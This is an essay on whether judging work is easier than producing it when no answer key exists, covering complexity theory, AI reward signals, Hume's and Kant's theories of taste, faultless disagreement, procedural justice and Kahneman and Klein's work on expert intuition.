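# Checking work that has no right answer: research directions, moral advice, writing and design

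## The claim that checking is easier than producing

Computer scientists and AI researchers often say that verification is easier than generation. Generation means producing a piece of work, such as a proof, an essay or a research plan. Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is correct or good, or which of two pieces is better. The claim matters to anyone who delegates work, because delegation is only worthwhile if checking the result takes less effort than doing the job. It matters a great deal in AI, where developers train systems by having people or programs score their output.

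Sudoku is a strong example of a task where checking is easier than producing. The solver has to complete a partly filled nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. Fifty empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but a hard puzzle can still take an evening. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes. The checker reads the nine cells in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, 243 glances in all, and confirms that the original digits haven't changed. The rules also supply a ground truth, a fact about correctness that doesn't depend on the checker's verdict and can be used to score it. If a checker passes a grid with two 7s in the same row, someone else can show that the verdict is wrong.

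An essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre takes days to write and ten minutes to read, so in one sense it is like the sudoku. But if one competent reader calls it excellent and another calls it glib, they can't settle the disagreement by checking rows, as they could with a sudoku. Some parts of the essay, such as the traffic figures, can be checked against facts, but this can be surprisingly slow. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. In ten minutes, a reader can only judge the essay as a whole, and nobody has an independent way of telling whether that judgment is right.

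### The source in computer science

The intuition that checking is easier than producing owes much of its authority to a famous open problem, P versus NP. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* introduces it with the example of a guest at a party who wonders whether she knows anyone there. To find out on her own, she has to walk around and look at every face. If the host says that she must know Rose, over by the dessert tray, she can confirm it with one glance.

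Formally, a problem belongs to the class NP if there is a checking procedure V(*x*, *w*) that takes a problem instance *x*, such as an unfinished grid, and a proposed solution *w*, and accepts some *w* exactly when *x* has a solution. The proposed solution must not be vastly longer than *x*, and V must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. A problem belongs to the class P if a procedure can work out from *x* alone, also in polynomial time, whether a solution exists. Everything in P is in NP. The P versus NP question is whether everything in NP is also in P. Wikipedia's *P versus NP problem* recounts that John Nash and Kurt Gödel raised this question in letters in the 1950s and that Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971.

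Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly, but nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture about polynomials, VP ≠ VNP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that such a proof would not automatically settle P versus NP.

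A familiar reply among alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) is that a proof that P ≠ NP would imply very little about essays. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the proof would show only that some easily checked problems are harder to solve than to check. That is a much smaller claim than "checking is generally easier", because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check.

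Outside the class, checking can be harder than producing. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is trivial. A program that prints "hello" and ends will do. Deciding whether someone else's program halts can be hard. Running it settles the question only if it stops. Until then, it may stop in the next minute or never, however long one has waited. Reading the code may not help either. A ten-line program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false, so deciding whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

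No procedure, however clever, can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the result: it loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "never halts". Either way, the procedure is wrong about this program. Checking whether a program halts is therefore impossible in general, even though writing one can take a single line.

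There are two decent objections to giving the halting example much weight. The technical one is that if the question is fixed and a reliable method for solving it exists, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the submission and run the method herself. Checking is harder in the halting example because the two tasks differ: the writer can choose one convenient program, but the judge must handle any program. The practical objection is that a customer who wants a program that halts doesn't need to judge the hard cases, because she can send back a program she doesn't understand and ask for a plainer one.

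Both objections are much weaker when the work is an essay. A teacher who solves a sudoku with a single solution can check her pupils' answers against her own. She can't check essays on road charges that way, even if she has written an excellent one herself, because a pupil's essay may argue the opposite and be just as good. Sending back whatever isn't obviously good can also mean turning away some of the best work, such as an unusual research idea whose merit isn't obvious at first.

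### The everyday version

People who believe the claim rarely rest it on complexity theory alone. The broadest case for it is Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he worked on alignment at OpenAI. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Companies spend far less time judging employees than the employees spend working, and reviewers take hours to judge scientific papers that took months to produce.

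The list is good, but it has the same selection problem. Leike himself notes that any sport worth watching has this property, since the audience has to be able to tell who is ahead. Contests in which nobody could tell good play from bad would draw no crowd, so nobody thinks of them as examples. He also says the claim fails for nutritional supplements. Judging one takes laboratory equipment, and buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, so the market fills up with products that don't contain what the label promises. He lists signatures and encryption as further exceptions, since signing one's name, for example, is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

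In a talk the following year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) granted the exceptions and asked whether the claim fails for the work people care about. He thought it holds for academic research, including alignment research. His most interesting argument is that if such research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person with a good idea could not convince anyone of it, and everyone else would have to wait until they had the same idea. Researchers do convince one another, so the argument has some merit. But they also convince one another of things that turn out to be false, so it shows only that they reach verdicts easily, not that the verdicts are right.

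### Why AI developers need a cheap check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run repeats this cycle many times, so a check that takes a professor an afternoon is hardly usable, even if the professor's judgment is excellent.

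Wei, an AI researcher, concludes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this the verifier's law, though he uses "proportional" loosely, since he measures neither quantity. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just sorted into right and wrong.

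A sudoku meets the first four conditions, and averaging over many puzzles makes up for the fifth. An essay fails the first because people don't agree on what a good essay is. Without that agreement, it is unclear what quality the check should track, and the ranking depends on who does it. Speed and scale are easy to achieve, because a language model can score thousands of essays in the time a teacher needs for one. A developer can therefore fully meet those two conditions and be no closer to meeting the first.

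Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a good set of tests lets people check code without reading it. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it faster to mark answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but the list may omit a correct answer. For some questions, making the key takes years. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would need a long study.

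Where no answer key exists, developers have mostly used a measurable proxy for quality, usually which of two answers people prefer. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that looking good to people is a different objective from solving the problem, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke.

Selection for tasks that are easy to check also affects how progress is measured. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that tasks which are hard to grade rarely get into benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Since easily graded tasks also make good training material, benchmark scores probably overstate how well models do on other tasks. The post's evidence is thin (an impression that models do worse when people grade by hand), but the mechanism is plausible.

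### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks that mislead the judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe these differences using Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

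A single piece of work can raise both kinds of question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said that it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Whether a proof is correct is a well-defined question, and software can increasingly answer it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic published their VP ≠ VNP proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. No such program exists for checking whether a proof teaches us anything.

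People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. Bowkis and colleagues note that people easily recognise pictures of buses, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. They therefore distinguish a class of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Errors on these tasks lean in one direction, so asking more judges doesn't cancel them out. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely believed in it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

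Under this definition, a judgment can be called flawed only if there is some standard it departs from. Physics eventually supplied one for judgments about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues place the steering of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks, which makes sense, because it eventually becomes clear whether a research direction was productive. They place writing among the easy ones because, they say, people can give a reliable training signal for it. But they offer no data on readers to support this, and it is not obvious what standard would make a judgment about an essay mistaken.

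Developers face this difficulty in practice. Leike had made the broadest case that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that his team at Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and that they didn't really know why. He expects to get around the problem, partly because decisions of taste take up little of his researchers' time, but he still counts research taste among the things that they "don't know how to evaluate reliably".

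So NP doesn't justify extending the claim from sudoku to research proposals, moral advice and essays. Three questions need answers first. One is what is missing when there is no answer key, because the answer may be a fact that will come out in ten years, or there may be no such fact. Another is what "easier" means, because a quick verdict can be worthless. The third is how the verdicts of several competent judges compare when researchers give them the same work.

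## Four ways a right answer can be missing

"There is no right answer" can describe at least four situations, and a checker should handle each differently. For example, a teacher marking essays and a foundation funding research both work without an answer key, but the foundation may learn in ten years that it backed the wrong project, while the teacher may never learn that a grade was wrong.

### Four tests

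An answer is *costly* if it exists now and enough investigation would find it. The test is whether someone with an unlimited budget could settle the question before anyone has to decide. One example is whether the traffic figures in an essay are accurate.

An answer is *late* if events will settle it, but only after the decision, and spending more money won't get it in time. Whether a research project will produce a working method is usually a late question. Sometimes the decision itself prevents the answer from arriving. If the foundation turns the project down, nobody carries it out, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Whether an answer is costly or late also depends on who needs it. The answer from a ten-year diet study is costly for a health ministry that can wait, but late for someone deciding what to eat tonight.

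An answer is *plural* if fully informed judges would still disagree about it because they weigh values differently. To test this, we would give the judges the results of a complete investigation, tell them what happens later, let them correct each other's mistakes, and see whether they still disagree. Nobody can run this test in full, but a rough substitute is to check whether disagreement shrinks as judges learn more. For example, researchers who disagree about a safety agenda may differ over facts as well as values.

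An answer is *made by the verdict* if the responses of suitable judges are all that makes the work good. The test is whether all suitable judges could be wrong together. Every engineer could be wrong about whether a bridge will hold, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for a joke to be funny if everyone with a sense of humour heard it for the first time, understood it and didn't find it funny.

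Whether judges would agree is separate from what would make them right, so a question can pass both of the last two tests. A joke that half of all good judges love and half hate is plural, and its funniness may still consist only in their responses. Someone can also think that informed people will never agree about eating meat but that one side is right.

The cases also differ in how hard they are to check. *LLM verification* (2025) separates "internal" properties, whose ground truth is human judgment, from "external" ones, whose ground truth is in the world, and treats the internal ones as easy to verify. That is right if anyone's judgment will do, since asking people is then enough. But if only suitable judges count, someone has to find them first, and that may be the hardest part.

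### Four pieces of work

Real pieces of work raise several of these questions at once. One example is a research agenda that proposes three years of work on a lie detector for language models. Another is an essay in favour of road charges. A third is moral advice to an exhausted man, who promised his mother that he would never put her in a care home. She now has dementia, and his adviser tells him to break the promise. The fourth is the design of a new screen for the ticket machines at a railway station.

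| | Costly | Late | Plural | Made by the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Does the pilot result hold up when another laboratory repeats it? | Will the detector work on models that don't exist yet? | Is a small chance of a large advance better than a likely small one? | Is the idea elegant? |
| Essay | Are the traffic figures right? | Will the charge reduce congestion, if the city introduces it? | Does cleaner air justify a cost that falls hardest on poorer drivers? | Is the opening funny? |
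| Moral advice | What do her doctors expect, and what are the local homes like? | Will she settle in? | How much does the promise weigh against his health? | Is the advice kindly put? |
| Interface design | Do passengers buy the right ticket more often? | Will the screen still work well after the next change of fares? | Should it favour hurried commuters or confused visitors? | Does it look inviting? |

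Most of the important questions about the ticket machine are in the costly column. A week of tests with passengers would answer them, even though people call design a matter of taste. The research agenda depends mainly on its late questions, such as whether the detector will ever work. If it never does, the agenda's elegance matters little. Of the four examples, the essay has questions spread most evenly across the columns. A fact-checker could settle every figure in it without knowing what mark it deserves.

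If judges agreed on every cell in the essay's row, they would still have to decide how far a good opening makes up for a wrong figure to give an overall mark, and informed readers can differ about that too. So a single grade for the whole piece is at least partly plural, even when most of its parts are not.

Late questions seem comparatively harmless when people can survive their mistakes, since the truth comes out in the end. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has generally progressed despite poor individual judgment, because researchers build on hypotheses, refute them and revise them. They add that this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. But if developers release a dangerous AI system because a safety assessment was too optimistic, the correction may come too late to help.

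### Qualified judges as the standard

*Of the Standard of Taste*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is the classic attempt to show that some responses to a poem can be better than others even if nothing beyond people's responses makes it good. Hume grants that beauty exists only in the mind of whoever perceives it. But he also thinks that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as wrong as someone who takes a molehill for a mountain.

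Hume's solution is that some people's responses count for more. A good critic has delicate taste, so she notices small ingredients that others miss. She is also practiced in the art, has compared many works, and has good sense and no prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

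The key in the story proves that the wine contained iron and leather, but not that either makes wine worse. In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) points out the same gap between detecting an ingredient and judging quality. Hume fills it with "rules of art", generalisations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. If a critic ignores a flaw that such a rule identifies, and that she would recognise in a plainer example, she has to admit that her taste is less delicate than she thought.

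The best-known objection is that Hume argues in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, which Windsor discusses, good art is what good critics approve of, good critics are those with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve of good art. Kivy thought the circle affected only two of the qualities, practice and comparison. Windsor thinks the main problem is delicacy, because nobody can tell whose taste is delicate without already knowing which features are beautiful. Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle only prevents us from *identifying* the true judges, whose verdicts might still make things beautiful. This saves the theory but makes it useless, as Wieand himself noted. Windsor adds that it also leaves no reason to believe in a standard.

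Windsor's own defence relies on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London, so people can identify some good works without first deciding who the good critics are. They can derive the rules from those works, use the rules to identify the delicate critics, and trust those critics to judge new works. This breaks the circle, in effect by using answers that arrived late, since the critics qualify on old works whose reputations have settled.

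The classics may not be a reliable test of critics. Windsor concedes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so a critic who rightly praised him in 1800 could have failed the test for doing so. Old works also survive partly because influential people copied and taught them. Windsor answers that a masterpiece needs everyone's consent, so critics have no privileged role in preserving it, but nobody can consent to a play if no copy remains. A new kind of work, such as ticket machine design, may also have no classics to test critics on.

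A deeper objection is that Hume needs a reason why these five qualities make someone a suitable judge. He appeals to universal agreement that they are valuable, but Windsor doubts that everyone agrees, since some dance music may be best appreciated drunk. Choosing the judges therefore already requires a judgment of value, and a different choice could give a different standard.

Hume didn't think his standard settled everything, and he allowed that good judges could reach different answers. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, he says, and one critic forgives twenty faults for a single fine stroke while another can't. Where such differences are blameless on both sides, "we seek in vain for a standard".

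He is stricter about morals. He thinks modern readers should excuse an ancient poet whose princesses fetch water, but not one who presents cruelty without blaming it. He also warns that people can seem to agree about moral principles only because they use the same words. Everyone approves of charity, but the word already implies praise, so recommending it adds almost nothing. Critics likewise all praise elegance but disagree about which books have it. A rule that advice should be honest and compassionate would win general agreement but wouldn't help the man with the promise.

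### Assent without proof

Immanuel Kant thought that calling something beautiful makes a stronger claim than calling it pleasant. In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of Judgement*, he says that a man who calls Canary wine pleasant will happily accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*. Kant says it would be laughable to call a building "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls it beautiful demands that everyone else find it beautiful too, and thinks that those who don't lack taste.

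The speaker can't back up this demand with a proof. Later in *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant describes someone who dislikes a poem and is unmoved by "a hundred voices all lauding it to the skies". If famous critics show him that the lines he hates follow all the rules of beauty, he will sooner conclude that the rules are wrong than that the lines are beautiful. He is like a diner who is told that a dish contains only things he likes and still has to taste it.

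Kant's view of beauty fits the four cases awkwardly. He holds that beauty is not a fact about the poem that an investigation could find, so it isn't a right answer that merely takes a lot of work to discover. But he also says that when we call a poem beautiful, our claim to everyone's agreement doesn't depend on counting votes, so no actual verdict makes the poem beautiful either. Its beauty depends on a response that everyone *ought* to have, which nobody can observe. A poll of readers can establish what they find pleasant, but it gives at most a hint about what is beautiful.

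In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Hume's joint verdict and Kant's idea of a shared sense to support the claim that scientific taste is more than personal preference. They treat citations as the scientific community's verdict and label the more cited of two papers as the better one. They trained models on about 720,000 such pairs, matched by field and date, and the most accurate model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs.

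"Which paper will collect more citations?" is a valid late question. It differs from Hume's question because he wanted practised and unprejudiced critics to judge, and anyone who publishes can cite. It is even further from Kant's, since counting citations is close to collecting votes, which he ruled out. By Tong and colleagues' definition, a researcher who admires a paper that nobody will ever cite has poor taste, even if her reasons are good.

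### Disagreement without a mistake

The plural case assumes that two people can disagree without either being wrong, which is harder to defend than it sounds. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel gives the example of Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that he isn't. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. Most people would say that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a proposition *p*, another believes not-*p*, and neither is at fault.

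A short proof seems to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue. If he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Nothing in the proof is specific to painting, so it also applies to essays and care homes.

Realists accept the proof. The plainest version of their view is that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even though nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people treat a dispute about the number of chairs in a room so differently from a dispute about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist says that both women may have reasoned flawlessly, though one still has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because flawless reasoning would then lead people away from the truth.

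Another response is that Olivia and Felicity don't disagree, because each is only reporting a preference. Against this, Kölbel imagines someone who believes on Monday both that Matisse is better and that she prefers him. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, she has changed her mind. She will now say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false, but that Monday's belief about her preference was true. She couldn't say this if the two beliefs had the same content.

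Kölbel prefers to give up a premise of the proof. On his view, it is a mistake to believe what is untrue *from one's own perspective*, and perspectives can differ about Matisse but not about chairs. People can still make mistakes about taste, for example by comparing two film stars after forgetting what one looked like.

*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) argues against relativism that real disagreement sometimes obliges people to reconsider. The disagreement relativists describe never does, so they may not have preserved disagreement at all. Crispin Wright once tried to defend faultless disagreement by revising classical logic. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021), he concludes that neither his earlier proposal nor relativism works, and he now favours the view that truth consists in different things in different areas.

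A checker can leave much of this philosophical debate unresolved, because on any of these views, more evidence won't settle a disagreement between two judges who have already seen all of it and reasoned well. But the meaning of a score depends on the view. A realist takes it as an estimate of an unknown fact, while a relativist considers it incomplete until someone says whose perspective it belongs to.

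A moral realist believes there is a fact about whether the man should break his promise, whatever anyone thinks. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) argues that realists can accept faultless moral disagreement if faultlessness is understood in terms of how people reach their beliefs. Two wise advisers may then both reason well, although only one is right. A moral question that seems to have several right answers could therefore have only one, which might take centuries of argument to find. In favour of realism, people argue about morality as if there were something to get right, and nearly everyone thinks learned defenders of slavery were wrong even when most of their neighbours agreed with them. But nobody can say what would serve as the key in the barrel and settle a moral disagreement.

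A moral anti-realist denies that there is such a fact. On this view, the advisers weigh the promise and the man's health differently, and nothing outside their attitudes makes one weighting correct. This easily explains why some moral disagreements persist even when everyone has all the evidence, and it doesn't require facts that nobody knows how to detect. It also doesn't make all advice equally good, since an adviser can get the facts wrong, contradict herself or overlook something she considers important. The hard case is a well-informed and consistent slaveholder. He may be making no mistake by his own standards, and his critics can condemn him only by their own standards. Some anti-realists reply that condemning someone never involved more than that.

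### When a fair procedure is enough

If informed judges can't agree, someone may still have to decide, and a fair procedure is an obvious substitute for a right answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the result and a procedure that achieves it. His example is sharing a cake, where the standard is equal slices and whoever cuts the cake takes the last one. A criminal trial is imperfect because the court should convict the defendant only if she did it, but no rules of evidence guarantee that result. Gambling is pure procedural justice because there is no independent standard for who should win. If people bet freely, at fair odds and without cheating, any final distribution of the money is fair.

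Checking a sudoku is like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose, because following the procedure correctly guarantees the right result. A committee that judges research agendas is more like a court, because it can follow every rule and still fund a project that was never going to work. A fair process is a good defence of a choice only where no right answer exists independently of the process, so it doesn't justify the committee's bad choice.

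The ticket machine is a better case for relying on procedure. After the tests, the railway company still has to favour either commuters or visitors. It could show the results to a representative group of passengers and let them vote. If the question really has more than one acceptable answer, there is no single right answer for the vote to miss, so the vote only has to be fair. A realist about the values involved would say that even this vote, like a trial, can be fair and still reach the wrong answer.

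Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. A distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets *could* have led to it. This matters when a language model predicts how a panel would vote. If the company wants to know whether passengers will find the screen inviting, a good prediction is useful, and the company can check it against real passengers. If the vote was meant to make the choice between commuters and visitors legitimate, a prediction can't replace it, because nobody has voted.

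### One judge against all the others

Suppose that ninety-nine judges approve a piece of work and one objects. Can she be right?

If an answer exists but is hard to check, one person who disagrees with ninety-nine others can be right and can prove it. Sancho's kinsmen, who tasted iron and leather in a wine, were proved right when someone emptied the barrel and found a key on a leather thong. Similarly, a reader who doubts a traffic figure can look it up. The ninety-nine others' agreement is still evidence against her. Even Kant, who gives the majority no authority over beauty, accepts that a man who sees a wood where everyone else sees a town should begin to doubt his eyes.

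If the evidence that settles a question comes later, someone can be right without being able to show it in time. A physicist who rejected the aether in 1870 would have been right, though the evidence against it was still years away. But other lone dissenters of his time were presumably wrong, and a committee in 1870 would have had trouble telling him apart from them.

If the answer is plural, the number of people who disagree with her has no bearing on whether she is right. Suppose she opposes the new screen because she gives more weight to confused visitors than the others do. They can outvote her, and the vote may be fair, but they can't point to a fact that shows she is wrong. On Kölbel's view, her judgment can be true from her perspective and false from theirs. A realist would say she may simply be right, as a lone abolitionist in an assembly of slaveholders would have been.

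If the verdict makes the answer, whether a lone dissenter can be right depends on whose verdict counts. If the standard is the audience's reaction, she can't be right, because a joke that made ninety-nine out of a hundred people laugh was funny to that audience. By Hume's standard, she can be right if the other judges are unsuitable, perhaps because they are prejudiced or read the work in a hurry. Windsor mentions Víctor Durà-Vilà's proposal that a true judge sometimes also needs courage, to champion works that face a prevailing prejudice. If all hundred judges are suitable, Hume has to attribute her objection to a hidden defect in her taste or a blameless difference of temperament, and neither makes the other judges wrong.

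Kant describes a young poet who insists that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends disagree. Their verdict may give him reason to doubt his own, but neither side can prove the other wrong. The poet later abandons his opinion of his own accord, once practice has sharpened his judgment.

In all four cases, the panel sees one low score and ninety-nine high ones on the day of the meeting. An average hides the differences between the cases, so the panel learns more by asking the dissenter what would change her mind. She may name a figure that someone can look up, or a result that won't arrive for years. If she says no fact would change her mind, the panel can ask whether she weighs something differently or just wants the others to reread the piece.

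## Cheaper, more accurate or less accountable: three meanings of "easier"

People who say that judging is easier than producing may mean that it is *cheaper*, because a verdict takes less time and skill than the work. They may mean that it is *more accurate*, because judges get their verdicts right more often than producers get their work right. Or they may have noticed that judges are *less accountable*, because hardly anyone shows that a judge was wrong or holds her responsible for it. Someone who delegates work needs judging to be both cheap and accurate. The lack of accountability makes judging more comfortable for the judge but doesn't help the person relying on her.

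A popular everyday argument runs these claims together. Diners can judge food they can't cook, so judging must be easier than cooking. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The diner couldn't have cooked the soup.
2. She reaches a verdict after one spoonful.
3. Her verdict is usually right.
4. Hardly anyone ever proves her wrong.

The diner can judge the soup from one spoonful without being able to cook, but this shows only that judging takes little skill or effort. Whether her verdict is usually right depends on what she is judging. She can hardly be wrong about whether she likes the soup, because her own response settles it. When she judges whether the other guests will like it, she is guessing from a sample of one. A cook with a thermometer knows better than she does whether the chicken in it is safe to eat, since contaminated chicken often tastes fine. The argument sounds convincing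 because people picture the diner deciding whether she likes the soup, then apply the conclusion to much harder questions.

Hardly anyone proves her wrong, which shows only that she is less accountable. If people regularly checked her verdicts, it would also be evidence that she is accurate, but at most dinner tables nobody checks them.

A judge's accuracy also isn't directly comparable to a producer's success rate. Suppose a foundation receives 100 research proposals, of which 5 would lead to something useful. The producers have succeeded 5% of the time. A judge who rejects every proposal unread is right 95% of the time, but her judgments are useless. A better test is whether the proposals a judge accepts are better, on average, than the full set. Suppose an expert recognises 4 of the 5 good proposals and 76 of the 95 bad ones, so she is right 80% of the time. She accepts 4 good proposals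 and 19 bad ones. This raises the share of good proposals from 5% to 17%, which is a worthwhile improvement, but most of what she accepts is still bad.

### A judge who flips a coin

A judge in an essay competition could flip a coin for each entry. He would spend two seconds on an essay that took its author a week, and he would need no skill. Because the competition has no answer key, nobody could show that any one of his verdicts was wrong. He would be right half the time if there is a fact about which essays deserve to go through, and otherwise his verdicts would be neither right nor wrong.

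Judging is much easier for him than writing would be, but his verdicts are worthless, so the speed of real reviewers doesn't by itself show that their verdicts are any good. Unlike him, real reviewers read the essays, but reading makes them slower, so it can't count in their favor in an argument from speed. Anyone who thinks reading makes their verdicts better than his should be able to name a check that they would pass and he would fail.

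### Five checks that could expose him

The simplest check is to *repeat the judgment*. If the organisers give him the same ten essays a month later under new titles, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the same ten verdicts. Experts can also do surprisingly badly on this check. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Goldberg, built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases, where it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the clinicians' inconsistency, whereas a model always gives the same answer to the same case.

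*Comparing independent judges* can expose a judge who consistently applies a bad rule, which repetition can't do. For example, a judge who passes every essay with an odd number of words will agree with a careful colleague only about half the time. But the comparison misses faults that all the judges share, such as a preference for long essays. It can also make the only judge who has noticed a real problem look incompetent.

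*Later outcomes* can expose even a fault that all the judges share, because they don't depend on what the judges think. But they are often missing or misleading. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list the difficulties for intelligence analysts, and several apply to funding panels. A prediction can come true because people acted on it. An unforeseeable event can make a sound forecast look wrong or a foolish one look right. The deadline may be arbitrary, so it is hard to say whether an analyst was wrong if he predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. Projects that a funding panel rejects have no outcome to check.

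The organisers can also test whether the judge answers related questions consistently, for example by asking him to compare essay A with B, B with C, and A with C. If he flips a coin for each pair, there is a one in four chance that he ranks them in a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. With many such triples, the organisers will soon be able to tell that he is guessing. A judge who always prefers the longer essay will never produce a circle, so this test can't detect her bias.

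Finally, they can ask for *reasons that survive challenge*. If a judge rejects an essay because its traffic figures are out of date, and the author shows that they are from last year, the judge has to change her verdict or find a better reason. But the coin-flipper, who has no reasons, may be good at inventing some, and an eloquent judge can defend a bad verdict for a long time. This check can also fail skilled people. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers took them through specific cases and found the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature.

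Physicists who believed in the aether would probably have passed all of these checks except later outcomes. It is hard to say what would count as a later outcome for an essay's style, so the checks might not distinguish a panel with good taste from one with a stable, shared and well-defended prejudice.

### When judges become skilled

Outcomes are often unavailable, but people might still trust judges because of their experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how expert intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed.

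They concluded that skilled intuition needs long practice with rapid, clear feedback, in a regular environment where cues that a judge can pick up reliably predict what happens later. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, since a burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and the commander soon learns whether he read the signs correctly. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet them, and in a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

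Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A funding panel could fool itself in a milder way. The projects it picks get money and good students, which helps them succeed, and their success then seems to confirm that the panel chose well.

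The four kinds of work differ a lot by this standard. A designer who watches passengers use a new ticket machine finds out the same day which button confuses them. A teacher may mark thousands of essays without ever finding out which marks were wrong. She does learn quickly whether her colleagues would have given the same mark, so practice may mainly make her better at predicting them. Someone who gives moral advice may hear that it worked out well, but not whether the alternative would have been better.

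Skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a neighbouring one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, auditors can be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. By analogy, a scientist who regularly catches broken experiments may have little skill at choosing research directions, because she gets quick feedback on the experiments and hardly any on the directions.

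She may not notice the difference herself. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know the candidates and could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he stayed just as confident about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a judgment is right.

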